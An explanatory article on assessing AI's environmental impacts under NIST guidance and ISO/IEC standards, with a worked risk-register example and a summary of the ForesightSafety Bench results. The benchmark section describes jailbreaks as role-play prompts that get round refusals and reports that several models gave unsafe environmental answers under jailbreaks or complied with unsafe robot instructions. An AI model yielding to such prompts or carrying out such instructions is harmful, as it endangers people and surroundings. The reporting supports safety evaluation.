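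In the July 2024 text, NIST acknowledged there was no agreed method for estimating AI's environmental impacts. BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, also describes AI measurement as still evolving. A company can still compare two options if it uses the same method for both, but it should be wary of comparing its result with another company's.

### What the ISO standards require

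ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the management standard known as ISO/IEC 42001, has stricter wording. An organisation that follows it "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". It must also assess how the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies.

That definition does not include ecosystems, so the organisation could treat a polluted river as an impact on the people who drink from it and overlook the harm to fish. The accompanying guidance on societal impacts covers the environment more explicitly. Its examples, as reproduced by the British consultancy AvISO, include effects on natural resources and greenhouse gas emissions.

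The standard then sets out a procedure. The organisation:

- decides on criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones
- estimates the consequences of each risk and, where applicable, its likelihood
- compares the results with the criteria and ranks the risks
- chooses how to treat them, and gets management's approval for any risk that remains.

The wording "where applicable" suits environmental costs because a running model certainly uses electricity, and the uncertainty is about how much. The procedure must also give consistent and comparable results when the organisation repeats it, which rules out making a new guess each year.

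The British standards body BSI (2025) publishes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, with a template for impact assessments. BSI describes it as aligning with environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. A company with an environmental team could therefore reuse that team's figures instead of starting a separate exercise.

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 20226, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems* (2025), gives more detailed advice on measurement. Its measures for data centres include PUE, water usage effectiveness and the share of renewable energy. Its supply chain measures include light pollution and how mines extract raw materials. The report also covers rebound effects, carbon offsets and ways to reduce the footprint, such as running jobs when the grid is cleaner or reusing an existing model.

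ISO/IEC describes the report as an overview with "potential metrics". The report excludes ways AI could improve the environment, so a company weighing a model's emissions against the fuel it might save would need another method to estimate the savings.

Neither document sets a maximum for energy, emissions or water. Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation writes its own criteria, so two companies could both follow the standard even if one accepts a footprint ten times larger than the other's. A certificate shows that a company has a procedure for managing its AI risks, but an outsider can learn little from it about how much pollution the company considers acceptable.

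### Testing what models say about the environment

Some organisations will want to test the model itself. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, made environmental safety one part of a much larger set of tests, which also covers weapons, deception and loss of control. They divided it into seven subjects:

- pollution and spills, such as dumping wastewater
- misconduct in recycling
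- overuse of fish, forests, minerals or groundwater
- damage to habitats, for example from construction plans that put speed first
- harm to biodiversity
- poor environmental decisions, such as favouring short-term gains when allocating resources
- AI's own footprint, including arguments that justify unlimited growth in computing.

They asked 22 models the questions directly, then repeated them with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, often by asking it to play a character without rules. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged each response against criteria for that subject. The score is the percentage of responses it judged unsafe, so lower is better.

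| Model | Asked directly | With jailbreaks | Footprint questions, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 27.3% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.4% | 58.8% | 61.3% |

Most models did well when asked directly, and six of the 22 gave no unsafe answers. The percentages imply only about 20 direct questions per subject, so one unsafe answer moves a subject's score by about five points. Small differences between models may be due to chance, but the gap between Llama's two scores is much too large for that.

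Grok 4 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers in response to jailbreaks, possibly because the models recognised well-known tricks and refused. A low score with these jailbreaks does not guarantee that a model will respond safely to a more inventive user or to an ordinary request in plain language.

Tong and colleagues report that jailbreaks had more effect on environmental decisions, pollution and biodiversity than on the other subjects. But the subjects hardly differ, because the seven scores, averaged across all 22 models, range only from about 11% to 14%. GPT-4o was one of the models tested and also judged its own responses, which it scored at 0% with jailbreaks. Human reviewers should check a sample of its judgements before a company relies on them.

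None of these scores measures a model's environmental footprint. Even the footprint questions test only a model's answers about energy, water and waste, and those answers could all be responsible even if the model used 50 times as much electricity as another model. A company choosing a supplier on environmental grounds would also need energy figures.

The conversations are also a poor guide to what a model does when it controls equipment. In a separate part of the benchmark, Tong and colleagues gave the models unsafe instructions for robots. In the scenarios about damage to equipment and surroundings, including spills, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 67% of the instructions, despite its near-perfect record on the environmental questions, while GPT-5.2 complied with 5%. The robot test is much more relevant to an agent at a chemical plant, and the plant would still need physical limits on what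 the agent can do.

### One entry in a risk register

A risk register lists an organisation's risks, who is responsible for each, and what they will do about it. Suppose a company is choosing between a small and a large model to answer ten million customer queries a month.

The company first assumes that each query uses 0.2–0.5 Wh on the small model and 1–5 Wh on the large one, including cooling and other overheads. These are illustrative figures within the wide range of published estimates. It also assumes that each kWh uses 3.6–5.4 litres of water for data centre cooling and electricity generation, at typical American rates.

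| Per month | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2–5 MWh | 10–50 MWh |
| Emissions on an average grid (345 g/kWh) | 0.7–1.7 tonnes | 3.5–17 tonnes |
| Emissions on any grid from 40 to 600 g/kWh | 0.08–3 tonnes | 0.4–30 tonnes |
| Water consumed | 7–27 cubic metres | 36–270 cubic metres |

For example, ten million queries at 5 Wh each use 50 MWh. At 345 grams of emissions per kWh, that comes to about 17 tonnes. Making the hardware might add another eighth to that total.

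On the same grid, the large model causes 2 to 25 times the emissions of the small one. The emissions ranges in the third row overlap only because the two models might run on different grids. The company should compare the models on the same grid first, then ask each supplier where its model runs.

The entry in the register could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Avoidable electricity use, emissions and water use from the choice of model |
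| Decision | Use the small model, subject to a trial of its accuracy |
| Owner | Head of customer service, who has the authority to change the model |
| Supporting data | Sustainability team, using suppliers' figures and monthly bills |
| Limit | 10 MWh a month |
| Review | Every six months, or immediately if estimated use passes the limit or the supplier changes the model or its location |
| What would reverse the decision | A trial showing that the large model prevents enough costly mistakes |

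The risk owner should be someone who can change the outcome. A sustainability officer can calculate the emissions but might have no say over which model the company buys. The 10 MWh limit is double the highest estimate for the small model, so the company would reach it if, for example, queries doubled and each used 0.5 Wh.

The supplier may not disclose its energy use. The documentation required by the AI Act would not help, because only regulators can request it. The company could ask for the figure in its contract, or track the number of tokens on its bill. Token counts are an imperfect measure of energy use, but if the average query suddenly uses five times as many tokens, it probably uses more energy too.

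Accuracy is the greatest uncertainty in this decision. If the large model's error rate were one percentage point lower, it would make 100,000 fewer mistakes a month. At the top of the range, its extra emissions are about 17 tonnes, which would do roughly $3,100 of climate damage at $190 a tonne. If each mistake costs the company or its customers more than about three cents, preventing the mistakes is worth more than avoiding the emissions.

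That calculation leaves out water, hardware and the higher price of the large model, so the true break-even point would be higher. But a mistake that gives a customer the wrong medical advice or cancels the wrong insurance policy could easily cost more than a few cents. For a service that suggests film titles, the small model would probably still be the better choice.

A trial could settle much of this. If the small model is wrong 5% of the time and the large one 4%, the company would need to check about 7,000 answers from each to detect the difference reliably. It should also record how much computing each completed task takes, because a small model that reasons at length or needs several attempts could use as much energy as the large one. On these assumptions, the small model's energy use per task would have to be between two and 25 times what the company expected for that to happen.

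The company might be able to use both models. If it could reliably identify the hardest tenth of its queries and also send only those to the large model, it would use 3–10 MWh a month in total. This would keep most of the energy saving while improving the answers most likely to be wrong.

### How an assessment can go wrong

An organisation can easily score its environmental impacts without the score affecting any decision. For example, a company could follow NIST's advice to document its expected impacts, rate them "medium" and still buy a large model without considering a smaller one. Each entry in the assessment therefore needs at least one alternative, a limit and a person who has to respond if the company exceeds that limit.

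Offsets can hide growth in electricity and water use. Suppose the company starts with the small model at 3.5 MWh a month and its queries quadruple. On the average grid, monthly emissions rise from 1.2 tonnes to 4.8. If the company buys offsets for 80% of the new total, its reported net emissions fall to just under one tonne, 20% below the starting level. The data centre would still use four times as much electricity, and probably about four times as much water.

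To prevent this, the register should have separate lines for total energy use, emissions before deductions, clean-energy contracts and offsets. The deductions can be very large. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists warns that companies' true carbon footprints may be up to 662% higher than they report.

Efficiency measures can also improve while total emissions rise. For example, the final draft of ISO/IEC's technical report defines carbon intensity relative to a unit such as a person, a kilobyte or a unit of output. The company needs carbon intensity to compare models and total emissions to judge its effect on the climate.

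A shared severity scale can also give very different risks the same score. Many risk registers score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A chatbot is certain to use electricity, but this does little damage, so it scores 5 × 1 = 5. A model helping somebody to release a deadly virus might be very unlikely but catastrophic, and would score 1 × 5 = 5. The register would rank them equally, although the first needs a more efficient model and the second needs strong safeguards before release.

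Replacing the scores with dollars doesn't fully solve this. In the example, the large model would do up to about $3,300 of climate damage a month. A one-in-a-million monthly chance of a $3.3 billion disaster has the same expected cost. The company could pay for the climate damage every month, but the disaster might destroy the company and kill some of the people affected. It would be better to record continuing harms as yearly totals, and rare disasters by their probability and worst plausible outcome. The company could then set a separate limit for each, so that low emissions could not compensate for weak protection against a pandemic.

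Scoring every product separately can also hide a company's total environmental footprint. At $3,300 a month, this one service does about $39,000 of damage a year, which would count as "minor" on the financial scale that Saeri and colleagues used in their expert survey. A company with a thousand such services would do about $39 million of damage a year, which counts as "substantial", but no single entry in its risk register would show this, so somebody has to add up the entries.
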